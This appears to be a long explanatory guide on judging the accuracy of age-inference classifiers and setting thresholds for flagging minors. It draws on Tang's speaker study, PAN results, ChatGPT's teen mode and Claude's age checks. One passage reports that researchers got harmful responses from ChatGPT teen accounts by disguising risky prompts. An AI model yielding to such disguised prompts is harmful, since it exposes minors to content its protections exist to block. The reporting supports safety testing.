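Tang's best classifier put 73% of the test speakers in the correct age group out of five. Readers can use the paper's tables to work out how far to trust that figure, and the same checks work on most papers in the field. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below about Tang's test speakers are calculated from the published scores.

### How many speakers are behind the 73%

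Tang's published accuracies suggest that the test set had 106 speakers and that the best classifier got 77 of them right. A t-test elsewhere in the paper supports that size. It compared the utterance lengths of male and female speakers and had 526 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of people compared, so the study had 528 speakers. Researchers often set aside a fifth of their data for testing, and a fifth of 528 is 105.6, which scikit-learn rounds up to 106.

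A different 106 speakers would have given a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval estimates how different. If a classifier is right about a share *p* of *n* people, the interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Tang this is (0.7445 ± 0.0868) ÷ 1.0362, or about 63% to 80%. The classifier has clearly learned something about age, because even 63% is far above the majority baseline of 40% (42 of the 106). But if another paper reported 65% or 80% on a test of the same size, the difference could easily be chance.

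Narrowing the interval to three points either side of 73% would take about 850 test speakers, more than the Spoken BNC2014 contains. Cross-validation on all 528 speakers would narrow it to roughly 69% to 76% if accuracy stayed the same.

The Wilson interval also assumes that the researcher chose one classifier before seeing the test results. Tang reports 25 combinations of model and features on the same speakers, and the headline accuracy is the highest of the 25. Picking the highest score favours models that were lucky on the test speakers. If the five models trained on word features each had a true accuracy of 66%, the average of their scores, and made independent errors, the best of the five would score about 71% on average with 106 test speakers. The real effect is probably smaller, because models tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes. To avoid this problem, researchers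 usually choose the model using a third group of speakers, the validation set, and then run it once on the test set.

Tang also used one random seed, 42, throughout, so the paper shows only one division of the speakers and one training run per model. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021) retrained a published age model for Reddit users with the original code and settings. The retrained model's ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking ability, was 0.80, compared with the 0.88 the paper reports for the original. The paper names random seed variation as the likely cause of the difference. Several runs with different seeds would show whether a result is typical.

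An interval for accuracy accounts only for what varied in the test. Lee gives an interval of 88% to 97% for Claude Fable 5's accuracy at matching exam answers to writers, based on 108 judgements. All 108 concern the same three texts, so the interval doesn't extend to other writers. The judgements also depend on one another, because the model had to use each label once, so getting two right guaranteed the third. Lee therefore counted correct answers per session when comparing models with chance. GPT-4o got all three wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, where random matching would average 14.

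### What a weighted average can hide

Recall equals accuracy in every row of Tang's table. This is what happens when a researcher averages recall over the age groups and weights each group by its size. If group *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* test speakers and the classifier gets *c*ₖ of them right, the group's recall is *c*ₖ/*n*ₖ, and the weighted average is

Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*c*ₖ/*n*ₖ) = Σ *c*ₖ/*N*,

which is the accuracy. The recall column therefore adds no information, and a reader who sees two matching columns should not count them as two pieces of evidence.

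Group sizes can be estimated from Tang's age statistics. A quarter of the speakers are 56 or over, and half are 34 or younger. Subtracting the 42 young adults from the younger half leaves about 13 test speakers under 20. The table shows two invented classifiers that would both have the accuracy Tang reports. The split of the under-20s between children and teenagers is a guess.

| Age group | Test speakers (estimated) | Classifier A correct | Classifier B correct |
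|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 13–19 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 20–35 | 42 | 38 | 31 |
| 36–55 | 25 | 17 | 18 |
| 56+ | 26 | 20 | 19 |
| All | 106 | 77 | 77 |
| Accuracy and weighted recall | | 73% | 73% |
| Macro recall | | 51% | 71% |

Classifiers A and B are both 73% accurate, but A finds two of the 13 speakers under 20 and B finds nine. For detecting young people, that difference matters far more than the accuracy. The real classifier did best on young adults, so it probably resembles A more than B.

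Macro averages reveal this failure but are unstable when groups are small. Here three children make up a fifth of the weight in macro recall, so one more correctly classified child would raise it by almost seven points. Even the teenagers' recall is very uncertain. If a classifier finds two of ten teenagers, the Wilson interval for recall runs from 6% to 51%.

### When a near miss should count

Most of Tang's errors fall between neighbouring age groups. Moisio, Porjazovski and colleagues (2022), in *Lahjoita puhetta*, measured how much such errors matter using a classifier that assigned recordings of Finnish speech to ten-year bands, such as 31–40. They scored it twice, the second time counting a neighbouring band as correct, because they thought it almost impossible to hear a difference between people of 38 and 41. The classifier used audio instead of transcripts, so its accuracy can't be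 compared with Tang's, but the scoring method would work for text too.

Under the lenient rule, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 79.3% for clips of up to three seconds and from 42.4% to 86.3% for clips of up to 50 seconds, so most mistakes were small. But the classifier got every recording from speakers aged 91 to 100 wrong, which the overall figures don't show.

Lenient scoring also makes guessing more successful. If ten bands were equally common, always choosing one in the middle would be right 10% of the time under the strict rule and 30% under the lenient one. With Tang's wider groups, labelling everyone 36–55 would be right for about 24% of the test speakers under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule it would count as right or nearly right for everyone aged 20 or over, which is about 88%. A lenient score therefore needs a baseline calculated by the same rule.

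Counting near misses as correct is fair when the boundaries are arbitrary and small errors do little harm, as when a linguist studying how speech changes over a lifetime uses a classifier that puts a 41-year-old among people in their thirties. It is unfair when a boundary has consequences, as 18 does for many online services. Under lenient scoring with Tang's groups, classing a 13-year-old as 20–35 would count as correct. Wide groups make lenient scoring too generous even for adults, since it would also accept 36–55 for a 20-year-old, an error of at least 16 years.

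### Four measures of the same guesses

Accuracy, macro F1, average error in years and correlation can rank the same systems differently. In this invented example, three systems guess the ages of five people who are 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55. Accuracy and macro F1 use Tang's age groups, and macro F1 averages over the three groups these people belong to.

| System | Guesses | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Average error | Correlation |
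|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten years too high | 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 | 40% | 0.33 | 10.0 years | 1.00 |
| Pulled towards the middle | 27, 31, 35, 39, 43 | 80% | 0.60 | 7.2 years | 1.00 |
| Always five years off, up or down | 20, 20, 40, 40, 60 | 40% | 0.33 | 5.0 years | 0.94 |

The system with the smallest average error has the lowest correlation and ties for the lowest accuracy. Correlation measures only whether guesses rise in step with real ages, so adding the same number of years to every guess doesn't change it. For example, when the 2011 regression model was moved to the cancer forum, its estimates ranked people reasonably well but were 17.5 years off on average.

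Average error in years doesn't show the direction of mistakes or which people they affect. The second system overestimates the ages of younger people and underestimates those of older people, with the largest errors at the two ends of the age range. Accuracy doesn't reflect the size of an error and depends on where the boundaries between age groups lie, which is why the second system scores so well on it. That system's macro F1 is lower than its accuracy because macro F1 counts each age group equally, and the system missed the only teenager.

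All three systems put the 15-year-old at 20 or over. None of the four measures would show this error directly, so a child-safety team needs the share of minors that a system misses and the share of adults that it flags as minors.

### More text, other genres and later years

Accuracy usually rises with the amount of text. Peersman and colleagues found this in their darknet study, using social media posts averaging 11 words. Their best method had an F1 of about 60% for four age groups when given one post. Two different methods reached 72% and 73% when given all of a user's posts, about 97 on average.

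The collection has 29,152 posts, an average of 97 per user, which implies about 300 users. A test set of one fifth would have about 60, so the accuracies of those two methods, 73.3% and 76.7%, correspond to 44 and 46 users classified correctly. The 95% confidence interval for 46 out of 60 runs from 65% to 86%, and a difference of two users is too small to show which method is better. One method had a perfect F1 for people of 50 and over, but that group probably contained only about four people.

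PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, provides a longer record of how genre affects age inference. In its author-profiling tasks, the organisers collected texts from people of known age and gender, and teams submitted programs that the organisers ran on authors they had held back. In 2014, the training and test texts came from the same four genres (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014, *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014*). In 2016, the programs were trained on Twitter and tested on other genres (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016, *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*). Both tasks used five age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, and included no minors.

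The table gives results for English. The share of the commonest group is a calculation from the published group sizes.

| Test genre | Test authors | Commonest group | Best accuracy, 2014 | Best accuracy, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 154 | 38% | 51% | not tested |
| Blogs | 78 | 41% | 46% | 59% |
| Social media posts | 3,376 in 2014, 348 in 2016 | 29% | 37% | 39% |
| Hotel reviews | 1,642 | 24% | 35% | not tested |

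These scores are much lower than Tang's, partly because adults of different ages write more like one another than like children. Each Twitter author in the 2014 task supplied up to 1,000 tweets, while hotel reviewers supplied about 1.3 reviews each. The organisers thought that both the amount of text and the spontaneous style of tweets helped, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

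The best score on blogs rose from 36 correct out of 78 in 2014, when programs trained on blogs, to 46 in 2016, when they trained on Twitter. One possible reason is that the 2016 programs learned from 428 Twitter users, whereas the 2014 programs had only 147 bloggers. The organisers also found both groups through LinkedIn, so the bloggers and Twitter users may have been similar people writing in two places. But the gain was only 10 correct answers, and only three of the 21 programs in 2016 beat the best of 2014. In Spanish, the best score on social media posts fell from 49% to 36% when programs trained on Twitter, although the 2016 test had only 64 authors.

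The 2016 blog results look much weaker against a baseline of labelling everyone 35–49. The organisers compared programs with random guessing, which got 19%, and all 21 did better. The baseline would have got 41%. Eight programs beat that, two tied with it and 11 did worse. Rangel and colleagues also measured how many age groups lay between the guess and the truth. The average distance on these blogs was 0.70 groups, and the baseline would have given 0.74.

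PAN results also show that scores on small test sets are imprecise. In 2014, the same team's entry got 63% on a preliminary set of 30 English Twitter users and 49% on the final set of 154. The confidence interval for the first result runs from 46% to 78%, so sampling error alone could explain the drop.

Some ages in the LinkedIn-based data may be wrong. Where a profile gave no birth date, the organisers estimated age from the year the person began a degree. They put anyone who started in 2007, for example, in the 18–24 group, which would be wrong for someone who first went to university at 30.

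Accuracy can fall much further on a new website than the PAN results suggest. When Peersman and colleagues applied their age models to users of the book site Goodreads and the pornography site Pornhub, accuracy fell to between 25% and 29%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four groups. Their gender models did better, reaching 72% on Goodreads. Peersman and colleagues suspect that the age models had learned the topics that each age group discussed in the training data, and that the different collection dates also played a part. They conclude that such systems need labelled text from the platform where they will run.

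Few studies measure the effect of time on its own. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, notes that researchers usually test age prediction on text from one period. The closest evidence here comes from *No Time Like the Present* (2022), which tested classifiers that moderate readers' comments on news. Their F1 fell by up to 0.31 on comments written later than the training data, and the loss generally grew as the time gap widened. Training on later comments and testing on earlier ones did little or no harm, possibly because later news discussions still use the older vocabulary. The period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so 0.31 may be unusually large.

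Age classifiers have the added problem that some language habits belong to a generation rather than an age, and the teenagers in Tang's recordings are now mostly in their twenties. A researcher with several years of data can test for both problems by training on the earlier years and testing on the later ones. A random split puts data from every year in both the training and test sets, which hides any loss of accuracy over time.

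Newer tests often change something other than the website or the year. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, made the clues to age harder to find in their test dialogues. Results on those dialogues don't show whether a system will still work on next year's conversations.

### How well people do with the same text

A score of 73% might be close to the best anyone could do with the transcripts, or well below it. Tang did not test people on the task, so the paper doesn't show which. A large experiment on Dutch tweets gives some idea of how hard the task is for human readers.

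Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, turned the task into an online game. They chose 200 Twitter users whose ages other people had worked out from tweets, profiles and accounts on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets from one user, with names replaced, and guessed the user's gender and age in years. After each guess, the game showed them the right answer. The game collected 41,989 usable guesses, about 210 per Twitter user, between May and August 2013.

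| Who guessed | Average error | Correlation with real age |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all players' guesses | 4.8 years | 0.87 |
| Individual players with at least seven guesses | 5.8 years | not reported |
| Linear regression on single words | 6.1 years | 0.81 |

People did slightly better than the word-count model, but neither was precise. The averages also make both look more accurate than they would on an older sample, because 121 of the 200 users were under 20 and the errors grew with age. Players overestimated the ages of younger users, but from the late twenties on they underestimated, by more as users got older. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people between about 30 and 55 write alike because working life pushes them towards standard language.

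If the players' errors had been independent, averaging 210 guesses would have cut the error from 5.8 years to about 0.4. It fell only to 4.8, so most of the error must be shared. The players read the same tweets and drew the same wrong conclusions, for instance about a 45-year-old who writes like a 30-year-old. They did not improve during the game, even though they saw the right answer each time.

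Nguyen and colleagues point out that the crowd's result is a benchmark, not an upper limit. A program can use patterns too faint for a reader to notice, and the regression used only single words. Longer texts should be easier for both people and programs. The readers in Zhang and colleagues' study were also right 73% of the time, but they chose between only two groups. To judge whether Tang's 73% is good, human readers would have to be tested on the same transcripts with the same five groups.

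### What a trustworthy result should come with

A paper or a company that reports an accuracy figure for age inference should also state:

- how many people the test included in each age group, and how the researchers knew their ages
- how they kept each person, and people recorded together, on one side of the split
- whether they used the test set to choose the model or its settings
- the majority baseline, calculated by the same scoring rule as the result
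- an interval that counts people instead of posts or recordings, and results from several random seeds
- the full confusion matrix, and which average lies behind any single F1
- how much text each person supplied, and the accuracy with as little text as the system will have in use
- when and where the training and test texts were written, with at least one result from a different source or a later date
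- how well human readers did on the same texts, if the paper describes the result as close to human ability.

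## Turning a score into a decision about a user

The right decision threshold depends on how much harm a false flag and a missed minor each do, and on the share of users who are minors. Test results seldom reflect that share.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose a user has probability *p* of being under 18. Let *F* be the harm of a false flag and *M* the harm of a missed minor. Flagging the user has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving them alone has an expected harm of *pM*. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

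*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

| Harm of a missed minor, compared with a false flag | Flag the user above |
|---|---|
| a quarter as bad | 80% |
| equally bad | 50% |
| 4 times as bad | 20% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 19 times as bad | 5% |

The formula needs a calibrated probability, corrected for the service's own share of minors.

Both harms depend on the product as well as the classifier. *M* is the harm that the protections would have prevented, so it is small if the protections are weak. In December 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests of ChatGPT on accounts set up for teenagers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that harmful responses rose to 82% once the researchers disguised their risky prompts. Suppose an operator sets a 10% threshold and then learns that the protections prevent only half the harm it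 had assumed. *M* falls from 9 times *F* to 4.5 times *F*, and the threshold should rise to 18%, because flagging more people would mostly inconvenience adults until the protections improve.

### From a balanced test to a real service

In its balanced test, Zhang and colleagues' full system found 90.4% of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the adults. If *r* is the share of minors found, *f* the share of adults flagged and π the base rate, then

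precision = *r*π ÷ (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

The table applies the same two rates to 10,000 users.

| Minors among users | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,522 | 478 | 310 | 94% |
| 10% | 904 | 96 | 557 | 62% |
| 5% | 452 | 48 | 588 | 43% |
| 2% | 181 | 19 | 607 | 23% |

When 5% of users are minors, most of the people the system flags (588 of 1,040) are adults. A precision of 43% can still be acceptable if the response is mild. If missing a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult, finding the 452 minors outweighs inconveniencing the 588 adults. Closing all 1,040 accounts would be hard to defend.

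The calculation assumes that real users resemble the people in the test, and they probably don't. The system would probably flag fewer ordinary adults than student-like ones. If it flagged a tenth as many adults, precision at a 5% base rate would be about 88%. It would probably also find a smaller share of real minors than of synthetic ones.

The base rate can also change which version of a system is best. Zhang and colleagues tested versions with parts removed, which show the same trade-off as moving a threshold. Here are three of them at a 5% base rate, again for 10,000 users.

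| Version | Minors missed (of 500) | Adults flagged (of 9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the quotation rule | 70 | 491 |
| Full system | 48 | 588 |
| Without similar cases, timing and scenario information | 39 | 1,344 |

Moving from the top row to the full system flags about four more adults for each extra minor found. Moving from the full system to the bottom row flags more than 80 more adults for each extra minor, compared with only about four in the balanced test. Someone who considers a missed minor nine times as bad as a false flag would therefore choose the version in the bottom row if half the users were minors, but the full system if 5% were.

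A service that checks every conversation also gives each adult more chances to be wrongly flagged. If the system wrongly flagged 6.2% of adults each time and the errors were independent, it would flag 47% of them at least once in ten conversations. Real errors aren't independent, since the same adults tend to look young each time, but false flags would still accumulate. Combining the evidence from all of a user's conversations into one score avoids acting on one unusual conversation, though it takes longer to reach a decision.

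### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was working on age prediction. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle. It planned to use the under-18 experience whenever it was not confident about someone's age, and to let adults prove theirs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called asking for ID in some cases a privacy compromise for adults but a "worthy tradeoff", according to Biometric Update's *Chat, am I old enough to flirt with you*.

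Text is only one of the inputs to OpenAI's age prediction. When the rollout began in January 2026, OpenAI listed the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI staff gave European online-safety workers a similar account in April 2026. Notes of that meeting, Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), mention language, activity, requested content and device settings.

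OpenAI has not said in these descriptions how much weight each signal gets. An adult who asks about homework late at night on a new account might look young on several signals. Results for text classifiers such as Tang's therefore don't show how accurate ChatGPT's age prediction is.

Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has placed users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version has stricter content rules and more tools for studying and for parents. The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be moved to the teen version.

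The account stays open after the move. ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it stops showing ads. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If Persona confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections.

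OpenAI's promise to choose the safer option when it is unsure is harder to apply than it sounds. According to The Decoder, about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's staff put the total at around 900 million in the April meeting. A new user about whom OpenAI knows nothing would then have about an 11% chance of being a minor. With a threshold of 10%, every such user would start in the teen version. A stated adult age lowers the probability, but many teenagers who want the adult version will lie about their age.

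OpenAI has since described a milder approach. It told Axios in October that an age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get extra content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). This spares most new adults the teen version, but it also gives a teenager who lied about their age up to two weeks with weaker protections.

### What is known about ChatGPT's errors

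The only published figure for missed minors comes from a leak. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarises a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. If that rate applied to all 100 million minors, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults each week.

The 12% figure is difficult to interpret without the share of adults whom the system flagged at the same threshold. Any classifier can lower its miss rate for minors to 12% by flagging enough adults. Each 1% of ChatGPT's adults is about eight million people, so a system that flagged adults at the 6.2% rate in Zhang and colleagues' test would wrongly flag about 50 million. The figure also depends on how OpenAI established users' true ages. If it relied on teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up, the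 12% is weak evidence of how often the system misses those who lied, who are the users it is meant to find.

The report caused concern because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" for erotic conversation. The mode would have allowed explicit text but not images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it. In the formula, adult mode would have raised *M* without changing the classifier. If it had doubled the harm of missing a minor from 9 to 18 times that of a false flag, the right threshold would have fallen from 10% to about 5%, and OpenAI would have had to flag more adults to run the new feature as safely as the old ones.

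Evidence on false flags is weaker. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were put in the teen version, and quotes one Reddit user who would rather close their account than send a selfie. These complaints show that false flags happen but not how often. People who are upset are the most likely to post, while an adult who never asks about restricted topics may not notice the change. OpenAI's help page describes age prediction as "not perfect" and gives no error rates.

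### The Common Sense Media test

The most detailed outside test of missed minors came from Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families. Its researchers registered several ChatGPT accounts with an age of 19 but wrote as young adolescents would. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They discussed puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission, and eventually said outright that they were 13. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that none of the accounts moved to the teen version and that ChatGPT never asked for proof of age.

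Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that one of the chatbot's replies reflected the clue. It began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing," but the account remained an adult one. This suggests that the model writing the replies and the system classifying the account work separately, or at least that one statement in a chat has little effect on the classification. A parent who sees a reply suited to a 13-year-old might also wrongly assume that the teen protections are on.

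A stated age can be strong evidence. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 5% of accounts registered to adults really belong to minors, and that minors are 50 times as likely as adults to say in a chat that they are 13. The statement then raises the odds that the user is a minor from 1:19 to 50:19, a probability of 72%. That would justify a switch to safer content under any threshold in the first table except the highest. OpenAI's case for waiting is stronger if adults often write such things, for example when drafting fiction or typing a question for their child. Fried reports that OpenAI deliberately requires several signals. Common Sense Media counted the missing switch as a failure, so the two sides disagree about how much evidence a switch should require as well as about the test.

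The test lasted only seven days, while OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the accounts might have switched later. OpenAI classifies accounts, so the number of accounts matters more than the number of prompts, but the report mentions only "several", all in the San Francisco Bay Area. The accounts also had no real teenager's device or months of use behind them, and OpenAI's system uses signals of that kind.

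The result therefore can't be turned into an error rate, but it fits poorly with a system that misses only 12% of minors within a week. If each account had an 88% chance of being caught, all three would escape about once in 600 tries. The most likely explanations are that the system needs more than a week, that it relies heavily on signals the testers did not reproduce, or that the 12% came from easier cases. If the system does need more than a week, it would also be slow to detect real teenagers who open a new account and say they are older.

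An unfinished launch is a less likely explanation. OpenAI expected to finish rolling out ChatGPT for Teens within two weeks (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*), and a screenshot from the age test is dated 11 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

OpenAI rejected the wider report, which also covered parental alerts, crisis support and homework. Its most specific objection was that much of the alert testing happened before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking. That doesn't affect the age test, which used unlinked adult accounts. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

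### How Claude excludes minors

Anthropic has no version of Claude for teenagers. Users confirm that they are 18 or over when they set up an account, and the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the notification email links to Yoti, an age-verification company. Users can take a selfie so that Yoti can estimate their age, photograph an ID, or share an "over 18" result from Yoti's own app. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result, and reinstates the account if the user passes.

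Wrongly flagging an adult does more harm on Claude than on ChatGPT. A wrongly flagged adult can still use ChatGPT for most purposes, but can't use Claude until they pass the check. By the formula, Anthropic should therefore wait for stronger evidence before it acts, unless it considers a missed minor correspondingly worse. It may have reason to, because a minor it misses gets a product designed for adults.

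Anthropic's page does not give the number of accounts the company has disabled or the share it has reinstated. The reinstated share alone would not give a false-flag rate, because some adults will not appeal and the rate also depends on how many adults the system checked and did not flag.

### Choosing what a flag does

Operators can respond differently to different flags, by asking the user's age, switching on safer defaults, requiring verification before further use, or closing the account. Each response harms a wrongly flagged adult by some amount *a* and benefits a real minor by some amount *b*, so it is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user is a minor is above *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

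| Response | Harm to an adult | Benefit to a minor | Better than nothing above | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user's age | 0.1 | 2 | 5% | 5–11% |
| Safer defaults | 1 | 9 | 10% | 11–57% |
| Verification before further use | 5 | 12 | 29% | 57–83% |
| Account closure | 20 | 15 | 57% | above 83% |

The last column differs from the one before it because a response can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another response. For a user with a 40% chance of being a minor, requiring verification has an expected value of 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.8, which is better than doing nothing, but safer defaults have an expected value of 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.0. Different figures would move the boundaries, and an operator who judges the harms differently could drop a response altogether.

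**Asking** users their age takes adults almost no effort, and it is underused for users whose scores fall in the uncertain middle range. Zhang and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to their own rule, which treats a dialogue with too little evidence as an adult's. But a child who gave a false age at sign-up can give it again. Asking might still have worked in the Common Sense Media test, where the users volunteered that they were 13.

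**Safer defaults** suit a system that makes many mistakes, because an adult can ignore most of the changes and a minor keeps a useful service. They only work if the protected version is noticeably safer than the ordinary one. The October report found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay on teen accounts, but that after the teen version launched, the share of prompts warranting help that got a reply naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%.

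**Verification** is far more reliable than guessing age from language, but it puts the burden on the people the system has misjudged. Among 10,000 users, 5% of them minors, the full system of Zhang and colleagues would ask 588 adults and 452 minors for a selfie or an ID. Requiring verification from everyone at sign-up would remove the need for age prediction, but all 9,500 adults would have to be checked. Fowler argues that OpenAI should either detect teenagers much faster or introduce stronger checks before giving access.

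**Closing an account** makes sense only where minors are not allowed to use the service at all, and only if the evidence is strong or the user can quickly get the account back. A teenager who loses an account may also move to a chatbot with no protections and could end up worse off. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer. With age detection as it was in the October test, such a ban would mainly remove teenagers who had been honest about their age.

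### Appeals and the errors nobody reports

An appeal process reduces the harm of a false flag, which justifies a lower threshold. How much lower depends on who can use the process. In January OpenAI described the selfie check as a "fast, simple way" for misjudged users to restore full access, and told them they could start at any time. According to the current help page, adults whom an updated prediction has moved to the teen version can still verify at any time, but availability varies for other accounts, and a temporary fault in the mobile app shows the option to some people who can't use it.

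At both companies, users appeal by supplying new evidence of age. Neither describes a way to have a person review the conversations or other signals behind the flag, although OpenAI's help page gives an email address for objections to its use of data for age prediction. Zhang and colleagues recommend offering human review, as well as correction or appeal, in uncertain and borderline cases. Human review would help adults who have no ID or don't want to send one. It would also be slow and imperfect. The human readers in that study did little better than chance on borderline dialogues.

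Selfie checks add a second age estimate with its own errors. A 19-year-old's age is hard to judge from a face as well as from language. A 17-year-old who looks older could pass, and because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified, the system would not catch the mistake later.

Appeals also give a company a biased sample of its mistakes, because an adult wrongly placed in the teen version is more likely to complain than a 14-year-old in the adult version, who has a reason to keep quiet. A team that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it, which increases the number of missed minors without anyone reporting them.

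To measure both errors, the company can check the ages of a random sample of users, including people the system did not flag. The sample has to be large. At a base rate of 5%, with the error rates of Zhang and colleagues' system, only 48 of the 8,960 unflagged users would be minors. Verifying 1,000 of them would find about five, with a 95% interval of roughly two to twelve. Refusals would make the estimate less accurate, because minors have more reason to refuse. The company could instead invite families to enrol teenagers of known age, with parental consent, and count how many of their accounts the system has flagged after a day, a week and a month.

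## Checking whose age is misread

Two age-inference systems can have the same overall error rates even if one spreads its false flags evenly across adults and the other concentrates them on a small group, such as young adults who write in a second language. A fairness check therefore calculates the usual metrics separately for each group.

### Error rates by group and by combination of groups

Checking a system that looks for minors requires both a false-flag rate and a miss rate for each group. This invented test of 2,000 adults gives the false-flag rates.

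| Adults | Tested | Wrongly flagged | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language writers, 18–29 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| First-language writers, 30+ | 1,200 | 24 | 2% |
| Second-language writers, 18–29 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Second-language writers, 30+ | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| All | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

The system classifies 96% of these adults correctly. It wrongly flags 9% of second-language writers and 3% of first-language writers. By age, it wrongly flags 10% of people under 30 and 2% of everyone else. It flags almost a third of second-language writers under 30, which neither split shows. On a service such as ChatGPT, where OpenAI asks misjudged adults for a selfie or an ID, that group would also give up far more privacy than the others.

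Miss rates need their own table, because a system that rarely flags anyone in a group can have a low false-flag rate there and still miss most of the group's minors.

As testers combine more traits, each group contains fewer people and its false-flag rate becomes harder to estimate. If a system flags 30 of 100 adults, the 95% interval for its false-flag rate runs from 22% to 40%. If it flags 3 of 10, the interval runs from 11% to 60%. Testers usually have to recruit more people from small groups, because a random sample contains too few of them. They should also choose the combinations before seeing any results, because among 30 combinations with identical true rates, one or two can be expected to look significantly different by chance.

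### Calibration within each group

A probability should be calibrated within each group of users as well as overall. Suppose a system gives 2,000 users a 20% chance of being minors, and 400 of them are, so the score is calibrated overall. Half of these users write in their first language, and 300 of that half are minors. The true rate is then 30% for first-language writers and 10% for second-language writers. An operator who acts on every score of 15% or more would flag all the second-language writers in this group, although only 10% of them are minors.

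### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

When groups contain different shares of minors, an imperfect system generally can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration. Suppose minors are 10% of a service's users in country A and 2% in country B, and the system finds 80% of minors and flags 5% of adults in both. For every 1,000 users:

| | Minors | Minors found | Adults flagged | Minors among flagged users |
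|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Country B | 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The error rates are equal, but a flagged speaker has a 64% chance of being a minor in A and a 25% chance in B. If the system attaches the same probability to every flag, that probability is wrong in at least one country. If it attaches the right probabilities and the operator acts only on those above 50%, the operator will act on every flag in A and none in B, so the error rates of those decisions will no longer be equal.

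The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. Let π be a group's share of minors, *m* the average score of its minors and *a* the average score of its adults. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the share of minors:

π*m* + (1 − π)*a* = π,

so

*a* = π(1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − π).

If minors average 0.60 in both countries, adults average 0.044 in A and 0.008 in B. The adult averages can match only if the countries have the same share of minors or the system gives every minor a score of 1 (*m* = 1).

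An operator who sets one threshold by weighing the harms of each kind of error needs calibration most, because the threshold assumes that the probabilities are right. With a single threshold, adults in groups with many minors will be wrongly flagged more often. The operator can reduce the harm with a milder response to flags or an easier way to verify age. If the operator equalises false-flag rates instead, a flag will be much weaker evidence in some groups than in others.

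### Age estimates from donated ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella break down errors on real conversations in unusual detail. In February 2026 they paid 1,057 adults, recruited through the crowdwork platform Clickworker, to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The donors lived in India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190), and reported their ages in a survey.

The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, to remove every message in which a user stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Based on the remaining messages, the same model then gave a short reason and chose one of four age brackets. It did this 20 times per person, first with 5% of the history, then 10%, and so on up to all of it.

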